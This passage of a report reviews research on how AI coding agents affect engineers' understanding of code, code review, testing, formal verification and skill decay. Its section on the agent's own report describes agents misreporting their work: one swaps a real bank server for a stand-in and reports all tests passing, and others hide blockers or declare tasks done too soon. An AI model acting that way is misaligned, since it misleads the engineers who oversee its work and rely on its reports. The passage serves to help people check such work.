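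The experiment used one small game, students, and a model that was already old when the results came out in July 2026. It is also only a rough guide to the choice between co-developer mode and implementer mode, because it compared writing most of the code with having an agent write it. A real co-developer can read the project, question the requirements and draft whole functions, but this chatbot did little more than a reference manual. Students with the agent sent it about six prompts each and could watch the game develop, so they were more involved than an engineer who returns an hour later to 900 changed lines. The results give good reason to expect weak comprehension in implementer mode, but they can't show how much a full co-developer would preserve comprehension.

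### Finding changes in familiar code

Oertel and colleagues let participants use chat in a more ordinary way. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant that could supply complete solutions, and both methods had to pass a set of tests. For a third method, they read only the description. The researchers then secretly altered the code, for example by turning a plus into a minus, and asked participants to find the changes. Each person also received an altered solution to the third method, whose code they had never seen.

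| | Written by hand | Made with AI chat | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Changes found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

The study measured comprehension by having participants look for changes that introduced faults, since people notice a change sooner if they know how the code should work. Their results on code made with chat were much closer to their results on handwritten code than to those on unfamiliar code. Describing the problem, reading the answer and fitting it into a program evidently teach people something about the resulting code. Participants said they found 59% of the changes in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code made with chat, so memory explains part of the gap between the two.

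People who used more of the generated lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each change. Balepur and colleagues saw the same tendency among students who copied requirements. The two studies used different tools and measured comprehension differently, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone.

Participants who rated their comprehension higher tended to find changes faster in the search. Even so, 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their handwritten code and the code they made with chat equally well. The difference may have been too small to notice in methods this short. Several people expected it to grow quickly in larger programs.

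### Working in someone else's project

Engineers mostly add to existing projects, where they have to understand the surrounding code as well as their own change. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a sports website of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. Their code passed more tests with Copilot, but they didn't understand the website any better. By the second round they had already spent half an hour in the project, which should have improved their comprehension scores. This familiarity may have hidden some harm from using Copilot.

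After writing some code, those who understood the website better went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the others. This may be how they came to understand the website, or they may have already understood it and known what was worth checking.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) studied ten professional web developers with an average of 6.5 years' experience. The developers had up to two and a quarter hours to add a tournament planner to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines, using Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had written instructions for all six tasks and could run 136 automated tests. In interviews, they explained how they had worked and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations of the first two tasks out of 14, comparing the developers' descriptions of their solution with the code they had submitted.

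The researchers divided the ten developers into an upper and a lower half by tests passed, and again by explanation score. Four developers were in the upper half both times, and four were in the lower half both times. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for explanation, saying "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for explanation.

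These divisions make the pattern look neater than it was. The performance cutoff fell between developers who had passed 65 and 67 tests, and the four developers in the lower half on both measures still averaged 8.5 out of 14 for their explanations. But the developer who passed 112 tests shows that an experienced professional can deliver mostly working software without being able to explain any of it.

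Surprisingly, the developers who explained their work best spent little time reading the code. The four who were in the upper half for both tests and explanation spent 1.5% of the session reading source files and about a quarter watching the agent. They also tried out the running application more than the others did. The developer with few tests and a good explanation watched the agent for 38% of the session, while the one who could explain nothing watched for about 12%. Perhaps people can understand a program by watching an agent build it, as they do in co-developer mode. This is only a hypothesis to test, because there were just ten developers and a screen recording can't show whether someone watching the agent was paying attention.

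Developers who gave weaker explanations asked the agent to check its own work in 22% of their prompts, compared with 15% for the others. The agent may have checked the software well, but its checks didn't give developers an account of how the software worked.

### Cognitive debt

If one engineer doesn't understand a piece of code, a colleague may, but problems start when nobody on the team can explain it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that was building a product quickly with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students first blamed technical debt, which means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. But it turned out that none of them could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

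Storey calls this loss of a team's shared understanding *cognitive debt* and connects it directly with Naur's theory. Storey distinguishes it from intent debt, which is the lack of written goals and reasons. If nobody at the shop remembers why refunds restore the voucher first, the team has cognitive debt. If no document gives the reason either, the team also has intent debt, and neither a new colleague nor an AI can recover the reason from the project. Teams have always lost knowledge when people left or forgot, but a team using an agent can also release a program whose theory, in Naur's sense, no human ever had.

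Writers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) applies it to individuals who lose recall, comprehension and a sense of ownership when AI produces their work. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, discusses it alongside the case of a developer who noticed during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation. That change in habits affects every project he works on, whereas an excellent engineer can have cognitive debt in one system and clear it by studying that system for a week.

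In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources. They define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding an individual or team has and the understanding its work requires. By this definition, nobody needs to understand every line. A team can safely know little about a prototype it will discard next week, but it needs to know much more about payment code that will run for years.

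Most measures that practitioners propose are indirect. Some are based on how long the team takes to recover from failures, or how often it withdraws a change because nobody understood a special case. These figures can get worse for many other reasons, and one source concedes that "none of these metrics measure human understanding directly". A more direct proposal is a quarterly audit, in which the team picks files that change often and contain AI-written code, and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues conclude that researchers still have to develop and validate measures for individuals and teams.

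The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to measuring the debt, though only for individuals. Using chat saved about ten minutes of programming, but people then spent half a minute longer looking for four changes and found, on average, about a third of a change fewer. That trade-off is worthwhile for a short method, unless they miss a serious fault, such as one that causes a customer to be paid twice. The result does not justify assuming the same trade-off for 900 lines of payment code.

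Many of the practitioners want a "comprehension gate", a rule that engineers must explain AI-generated code before it is merged. The best evidence for such a gate comes from the React experiment, in which people who had to explain the AI's code were much more likely to repair their program later. But they were learners working alone, and *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* points out that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

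Teams can also use AI to reduce the debt, by having it explain old code or quiz them about it. Storey warns against leaving this entirely to AI, since a project full of generated explanations may look well understood when nobody has learned anything from them. Storey also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, so that the team has to think it through. This is close to Naur's advice to start afresh, which used to be too expensive for most teams.

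One source in the review advises teams that test their members' comprehension not to record individual scores. Tavantzis and colleagues agree, because engineers who expect their managers to see the results have a reason to hide what they don't understand.

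## How generated code gets checked

Oversight is the human work of judging AI output, finding its faults and deciding whether to use it. To oversee code, an engineer needs to know what it does, what it should do, and have some idea of where it might fail to do that. An engineer who knows only what the code does can explain every line of the refund code and still approve a version that pays a customer twice.

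### The steps of a check

To check the refund code for double payments, the engineer has to know that refunds should never add up to more than the customer paid. She then looks for a point where the code might break this rule, such as between reading the total and writing a new refund. She gathers evidence, perhaps by sending two requests at once to a test copy of the service. Finally, she decides whether to merge the code, send it back or ask someone who knows more.

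A gap in an early step of checking makes the later steps unreliable. If an engineer doesn't know that tax applies to partial refunds, she won't look for a tax calculation, no test will fail when it is missing, and she will approve the code believing it is correct.

In co-developer mode, she has done much of the first two steps before the code is finished. Simultaneous requests and rounding came up while she was drafting, so she starts the review knowing what nearly went wrong. She also has some evidence from her trials, but they tested earlier drafts, and later edits may have broken what worked then, so she still has to rerun them on the final version.

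In implementer mode, the engineer knows what the code should do for the nine decisions in her specification. For the three that the agent made, she has to notice that the code contains a choice and find out what the right choice would have been before she can test it. She also has to work out where the code is fragile, because she didn't see it break during development.

But people who helped choose a design may miss its faults. Suppose she settled the question of simultaneous refunds in the first week by locking the payment's record, and now considers it solved. A colleague who missed that discussion asks what else could change the amounts, and they find that a customer can spend a voucher while a refund is adding money to it. The refund reads the voucher's balance of €10, adds €30 and prepares to write €40. Meanwhile the customer spends the €10, leaving zero. The refund then writes €40,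 and the customer has €10 too much. The lock doesn't prevent this because the voucher's balance is in a different record.

Oertel and colleagues found that people spotted planted changes more often in code they had written than in code they had never seen. However, those changes broke methods that had worked, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice that their own approach was wrong from the start. The fixation that Zhou and colleagues observed suggests that they often don't. The advantage engineers gain from co-developing code is therefore a poor reason to skip a second reviewer.

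### How better code can let more faults through

A simple model shows how the amount of code, its quality and the quality of checking combine:

escaped defects = changes × defect rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a team merges 40 changes a month, 10% of them have a fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. Four changes are faulty, and on average 0.8 of them reach customers. The team then adopts agents that write better code, and more of it. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

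| | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Faulty changes that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| With agents, review as good as before | 120 | 5% | 80% | 1.2 |
| With agents, hurried review | 120 | 5% | 50% | 3 |

The defect rate has halved, but almost four times as many faults escape review. The team merges three times as many changes, so more faults would escape even if reviewers kept catching 80% of them. To bring the number of escaped faults back down to 0.8, reviewers would have to catch about 87% of the faulty changes. If the team has 20 hours a month for review, they would have 10 minutes per change to do this, down from 30.

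The team might still accept the result in the third row. The share of merged changes with an undetected fault has risen only from 2% to 2.5%, and the 80 additional changes may be worth a lot. The formula also gives every fault the same weight, whether it is a misaligned button or a double refund.

There is good evidence that the number of code changes is growing. In the Faros AI data that InfoQ cites, teams that used AI heavily merged about twice as many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, through a company-wide mandate to use AI, until AI tools wrote most of their code. This creates a problem for reviewers, who can't review code as fast as AI writes it.

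Researchers know less about the defect rate. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that bugs were widespread in the studies it reviewed, and that the most common kinds made code do the wrong thing or become unstable. But the survey came out in late 2025 and mostly covers models that teams have since replaced. *AIRA* (2026) compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 matched files by people, looking for code that hides failures, such as a refund function that ignores an error from the bank and marks the refund as sent. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human files. Automatic rules flagged these findings, so some may be harmless, and the size of the difference varied with the programming language and the kind of check. If current agents show the same pattern, it raises the defect rate and also lowers the share of defects that reviewers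 and testers catch, because problems are harder to notice when a program carries on after a failure.

The share of faults that reviewers catch is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by using tasks whose faults they already know or can identify.

### How well people find faults

An early and influential experiment concerned security. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, and had 14 others work without AI. Most were students. They could all search the web, and they all worked on the same tasks:

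| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The group without AI was so small that each person accounted for seven percentage points of its results. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's experience, the difference in security between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Results for the C task were mixed, partly because many people in both groups didn't produce a working solution.

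On every task, though, people with AI were on average more confident that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the worst results. On the folder task, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure ones.

On that task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that would refuse to open any file outside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant wrote one that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. But in a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so "/safedir/../salaries" passes this check but leads outside the folder. Someone who doesn't know this can read the function carefully and find nothing wrong. In the C task, another participant did test the assistant's code, but the tests missed three faults, including a piece of memory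 too small for the text it had to hold.

Current models would probably avoid most of these mistakes, so the study is now better evidence about how people judge code than about the code AI writes. It suggests that when code works, people feel reassured about qualities they haven't checked.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger classroom study, looked at what happens once people know that something is wrong. It covered 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in ordinary language, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the platform had the model plant a small fault, such as making a counter go up by two instead of one. If the code failed, usually because the student's description was wrong or incomplete, the student received it unchanged. In both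 cases, students saw which test had failed but not what kind of fault they had.

When the first code students received had a planted fault, they resolved it at the next attempt 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural fault. Among students who chose to edit the code themselves, the rates were 92% and 63%, and a typical repair changed about four characters for a planted fault and 24 for a natural one.

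Pădurean and colleagues warn that the difficulty of planted and natural faults can't be fairly compared, because only students whose descriptions had already produced correct code received planted faults. The difference between the faults still matters for the two ways of working with AI. The planted faults resemble slips in carrying out a good plan, and beginners could repair them once a test had revealed the problem. The natural faults resemble gaps in the plan, and students had to work out what the program should have done before changing it. An agent that writes cleaner code will make fewer slips, so gaps in the plan will make up more of the faults left for reviewers.

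The students also had a lot of help, because the course warned them that the AI would make mistakes and they saw a failed test each time it had. A reviewer of 900 changed lines that pass every test starts with no such warning and no failed test. Nobody has yet measured how many faults experienced engineers find, unaided, in a current agent's work on their own projects.

People today may be less overconfident than Perry's participants. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who built a game with an agent knew that they understood it less well. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. They found what they call accountability anxiety, and describe how engineers have to rebuild enough understanding of AI-written code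 to answer for it. The company promoted AI heavily and assessed its use against a "maturity model". An engineer in such a workplace may know that she should read the code more closely but feel that she doesn't have time.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. Diligent, knowledgeable reviewers can become complacent too. If 95 of every 100 changes are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95 times, and she may not hear about the other five for months. Each good change makes the next careful reading seem less worthwhile. *Complacency with AI-generated code*, a warning from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how tempting it is to be less vigilant after a few good experiences with an assistant.

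Engineers can sensibly check a reliable tool's output less closely than an unreliable one's. Complacency means reducing checks by more than the tool's record justifies, which makes it difficult to detect from outside.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev, Li, Zhang and Hassan's collection of pull requests written by agents. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When they divided the reviews into ten stages of experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

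In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. The size of the agents' pull requests barely changed, which makes easier work a less likely explanation.

Yu and colleagues think the pattern fits habituation better than a reasonable growth in trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would still inspect the code just as closely. But comments are a weak measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good change has little to comment on. If the agents' code was getting better, approvals would rise and comments would fall without anyone reading less. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

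Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used the same collection but a different comparison. The study compares how 669 developers in 103 repositories changed after agents arrived with how 228 control developers changed in repositories with no agent activity. Subtracting the second change from the first removes trends that affected both groups equally. For example, if reviews became 20% shorter in both groups, the estimated effect of agents on review length would be zero.

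Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened among the controls, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The clearest effect Awan associates with agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing also improved, by smaller amounts, and developers' coding effort stayed stable. These results are close to the opposite of what one would expect if agents had made developers complacent.

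Awan's comparison is the better guide to whether agents caused the thinner reviews, because it includes developers whose projects had no agents. It can't rule out AI as a cause altogether, because developers in repositories without agent pull requests may still use chat assistants or have AI draft their review comments, and neither would show up as agent activity. AI may also have produced the longer descriptions and additional tests, in which case they don't show that people are thinking harder.

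More importantly, neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed. Faster reviews with fewer comments might catch just as many faults. For a team worried about its own reviews, knowing how many faults they still catch matters more than knowing whether agents are to blame.

A team can estimate what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting faults in some changes before review and removing them before release. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 60% of faults of that kind. The planted faults should include wrong decisions, such as using the wrong exchange rate, because planting only slips would measure only how well reviewers catch slips. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person. Neither takes much effort, but they didn't test whether these habits work.

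### Tests, and who writes them

Tests reduce the amount of code that people have to read. They can also be repeated without fatigue, so a test that once caught double refunds can keep checking for them. In co-developer mode, many tests come from unexpected results, such as an order that came out a cent short, while in implementer mode they come from the specification or the agent.

An agent's own tests can repeat a guess it made in the code, as happened with the exchange rate. They can also repeat a misreading of the specification. Suppose the specification requires a second person to approve any refund above €200. The agent applies this limit to each refund separately, but the finance team meant the total refunded on an order. The agent then tests that a €201 refund needs approval and that a €199 refund doesn't. Both tests pass, yet a support worker can refund €150 twice on the same order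 without approval.

The agent's tests would have caught a slip such as writing "less than" for "greater than", but they couldn't catch the misreading, because the agent had built it into the tests. If three of six faulty changes contain slips and the other three contain misreadings, the agent's own tests might catch all the slips and none of the misreadings. They would then catch half the faults, but running more tests of the same kind wouldn't catch the rest.

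The engineer can write the most important examples herself before the agent starts. She can also have a second agent write tests from the specification without seeing the code. If those tests fail, the two agents have read the specification differently, and she has found a decision it leaves open. If they pass, she has learned less, because both agents may have misread it in the same way. A model from a different company may be somewhat more independent, but it was probably trained on much of the same public code.

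She can also check the tests by deliberately breaking the code. If she removes the lock from the refund code and every test still passes, no test covers simultaneous refunds. An agent can make dozens of these breaks in a few minutes and list the ones that didn't make any test fail, so she only needs to read that list.

### AI reviewers

Many teams now have AI review code as well as write it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how developers respond to such reviews, using 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 GitHub projects.

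The best evidence that AI can find real faults comes from security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had withheld from general release, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts, most of them from independent firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical. The model was much better at identifying faults than at rating their severity. The experts confirmed 1,587 of the findings (90.6%) as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

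These figures measure how often a reported fault is real. They don't measure what share of all faults the model catches, because they leave out the ones it missed. In the illustrative team, hurried reviewers let three faulty changes through. An AI reviewer would have to catch about 73% of these to bring the number back down to the original 0.8. That is harder than catching 73% of all faults, because the faults people miss are likely to be subtle.

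An AI reviewer is most useful if it notices different things from human reviewers. *PROBE* (2026) reports in its subtitle that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. This is encouraging if the agents find bugs that people overlook, but less so if the maintainers saw the same bugs and thought they weren't worth fixing.

Faults like the double refund are hard to catch automatically because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, meaning that software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best, so a team may not need an elaborate system to benefit. But the AI can find an implicit rule only if the rule has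 left some trace in the project. The AI could ask whether the €200 limit applies to a refund or an order, but only the finance team could answer.

AI reviewers also create work for people. A person who gets 40 AI comments on a change may start skimming those too. Anthropic found that checking and repairing faults had become the bottleneck, and some maintainers asked the company to report faults more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, although some projects repair faults without announcing it.

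One solution is to make the AI provide better evidence. The instructions in *PROBE* allow an AI reviewer to claim high confidence in a bug only if it has tried and failed to disprove the finding and has read the surrounding code that could prevent the fault. If it can't produce a small program that triggers the bug, its confidence must stay low, however convincing its reasoning. An engineer can ask for the same evidence in everyday work. If the AI only comments that two refunds "may conflict", she has to investigate the claim herself. She can ask instead for a test that shows the code refunding €140 on a €100 payment, which would take seconds to run.

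### Machine-checked proofs

A test tries particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input of a certain kind. Somebody first states in a formal language the property the program should have. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program has it, and a small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invented argument and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

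Proving properties of software used to take years of expert work, which limited proofs to a few critical systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that connect fuzz tests to the libraries. They show that each program finishes normally for any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found.

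These proofs are far stronger than any number of tests, but they have limits. They assume that programs do one thing at a time, and they rely on a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. The libraries may also have other bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof, produced by experts and AI models together, that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 processor.

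A proof of this kind would not have caught the double refund, which happens only when two requests arrive at once and doesn't crash the program. To catch it, someone has to state and prove a property about refunds, and an AI can get the statement wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a mathematical example from another group's research. Researchers gave an AI a deliberately false claim to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI's translation made *x* a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, because it is valid for the translated statement.

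An agent might formally model a payment service as handling one request at a time, then prove that refunds never total more than the customer paid. The proof would be valid for the model, but the shop could still refund €140 on a €100 payment because the real service handles two requests at once.

Tolmach and Klaus cite several studies that suggest such errors are common. In one, the computer accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to mean. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. When models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary. But anyone can check the 3ˣ example, which doesn't depend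 on how good the model is at writing proofs.

Trying to prove code correct can be worthwhile even if nobody trusts the final proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI express a piece of software in formal language, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Stating exactly what a program assumes is a good way to find false assumptions.

A proof helps a human reviewer mainly by letting her read the property that was proved instead of the code. The rule that refunds never exceed the payment fits on one line, while the code runs to 900. She still has to check what that line means, for instance whether "payment" includes the voucher and whether the model allows simultaneous requests. This is again the first step of the check, knowing what should be true, and a short statement makes it easier to do well. The proof doesn't cover properties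 that nobody stated, so the three decisions missing from her specification would be missing from the proof too.

### The agent's own report

When an agent finishes, the engineer usually reads its report first, and the report influences where she looks. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the reliability of an AI's statements during the development of a program written entirely by AI. Two AI judges assessed about 3,900 statements. Proposed designs and repairs were notably less accurate than statements of fact, explanations of how the code worked and diagnoses of faults. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted a proposal against the AI if nobody adopted it. Human checks agreed with the AI judges in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of statement. This agreement supports the scoring but doesn't directly measure how often the statements were true.

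A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the agent can't connect to the bank's test server, so it writes a stand-in that accepts every refund, runs the tests against that, and reports that all tests pass. The engineer now believes that the service works with the bank, although nobody has tested it against the bank's server.

The makers of these systems know about the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, has a section on "blocker deception", which means models not reporting what blocked their work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI thinks some of those testers missed last-minute improvements.

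The engineer can't find an omission by rereading the agent's report, so she needs evidence from outside it. She can run the tests herself on a clean copy of the project, and look for tests that the agent skipped, deleted or changed to use a stand-in for the real system. The agent's command log will show the failed connection to the bank, even if the report doesn't. She can also ask the agent what it tried and abandoned, and compare its answer with the log. If they differ, she has good reason to read that part of the code line by line.

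## Whether experienced engineers lose their skills

The experiment with the Trio library showed how people can fail to gain a skill. An engineer who has spent fifteen years tracking down faults like the double refund already has the skill, but she risks skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

Skill decay is harder to prove. A single test can show that an engineer misses a fault, but showing that she would once have found it takes two tests, some months apart. She may also still have the skill but not use it, because she has grown used to an AI looking first. This looks like decay, but she could correct it by paying attention, whereas she would need practice to recover a lost skill.

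### What automation leaves for people to do

Long before AI wrote code, psychologists worried that automation would erode people's skills. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants controlled by computers. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

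Taking over is hard because something has usually gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, yet he has had less practice than when he ran the plant by hand. Someone who used to adjust the process smoothly may now overshoot and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from his own correction. His knowledge fades too, because people recall easily only what they use often. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to see how the process was behaving.

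Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automation of the time was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

Suppose an agent repairs 95 of every 100 faults in a payment service. The engineer gets the other five, such as a refund that goes out twice only when the bank is slow to answer. Repairing the 95 easier ones used to prepare her for faults like that.

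The comparison with Bainbridge's operators is weaker here because engineers often have more time to respond. Some of those operators had only seconds, or had to keep an aircraft flying while they worked out what was wrong. An engineer can read 900 changed lines twice, wait a day and ask a colleague. If the release goes badly, the team can usually restore the previous version. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Debugging also doesn't depend on the finely timed hand movements that plant operators lost.

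But restoring the old code doesn't recover duplicate refunds the shop has already paid, and an engineer on call during a busy Saturday outage is under much the same pressure as a plant operator. She also has to notice a fault before she can undo it. Extra time does little to help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for, like the participant who accepted the faulty "/safedir" check. So Bainbridge's argument about fading knowledge applies to software better than her argument about sudden takeovers.

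### What engineers say about their own practice

Engineers at Anthropic have described the same problem. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code. The company calls their concern the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade when people use Claude too much. One employee worried far more about this supervision problem than about being able to do the work alone.

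Another employee explained that engineers might lose skills because Claude often goes straight to the fault when debugging. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help solve it, but learns how the system works along the way. Engineers miss that learning when Claude finds the fault for them. A security engineer gave an example of why this matters. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and it took experience to see the danger.

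Others were less concerned. One said "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but no longer needed those skills and thought they would come back if that changed. Some said they were learning faster, and many had taken on work outside their specialism. For example, engineers who normally write server code were building user interfaces. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. That work can't have displaced much practice, because nobody would have done it by hand.

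All of this is self-reported, and the answers weren't anonymous, so employees of a company that sells coding agents may have been reluctant to say that using one had made them worse at their jobs. The usage records measure working habits. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People were stepping in less, which is a reason to expect that they got less practice, but the records don't measure how well they would have done alone.

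Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Of all 101 people who answered the second questionnaire, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using AI and 2% said they spent more. Among the 95 who answered both, no single task changed significantly, but the balance between tasks shifted significantly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

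Even so, the engineers reported spending only slightly more time on code review than without AI, and less on testing. Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of the checking doesn't feel like review or testing. They propose a new category, *supervisory engineering work*, for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They see this work as more active than the monitoring in Bainbridge's plants, because the engineer decides with each prompt what to hand over. This is somewhat reassuring about skill loss, since an engineer who corrects code still practises part of the craft. But the reassurance applies more to co-developer mode than to implementer mode, and Vella and Blincoe warn that their results may not hold for newer agents that work more independently. Their questionnaires also asked about skill development, but they don't report those answers in the paper.

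Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, collected more recent answers, between June and September 2026. Their 48 respondents were 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or educators. Each rated 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for working without AI and once for working with it:

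| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I step through code line by line with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I break a large problem into smaller parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
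| I restructure existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The first five differences are statistically significant and the last three aren't. If the ratings are accurate, people fix about as many bugs as before but less often watch the program run as they do. That would matter for skill loss because stepping through a program shows engineers the order in which things happen, and they need a sense of that order to suspect that two refunds might overlap.

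The small average difference for writing code is only limited reassurance, because respondents disagreed. Twenty gave a higher rating with AI, 16 a lower one and 12 the same. Some may have counted code that the AI wrote for them. The survey also did not define "programming with AI", which could mean anything from completing a line to running an agent for an hour.

Across all 26 statements, respondents with at least five years' experience gave ratings that were 0.64 points less favourable with AI than without it, compared with 0.10 points for the others. Experienced engineers may be losing more skill, but the difference could also arise because they have more years without AI to remember and may remember them fondly. Nine people who had never programmed with AI expected an even larger drop, of 1.27 points, so expectations alone can produce ratings like these.

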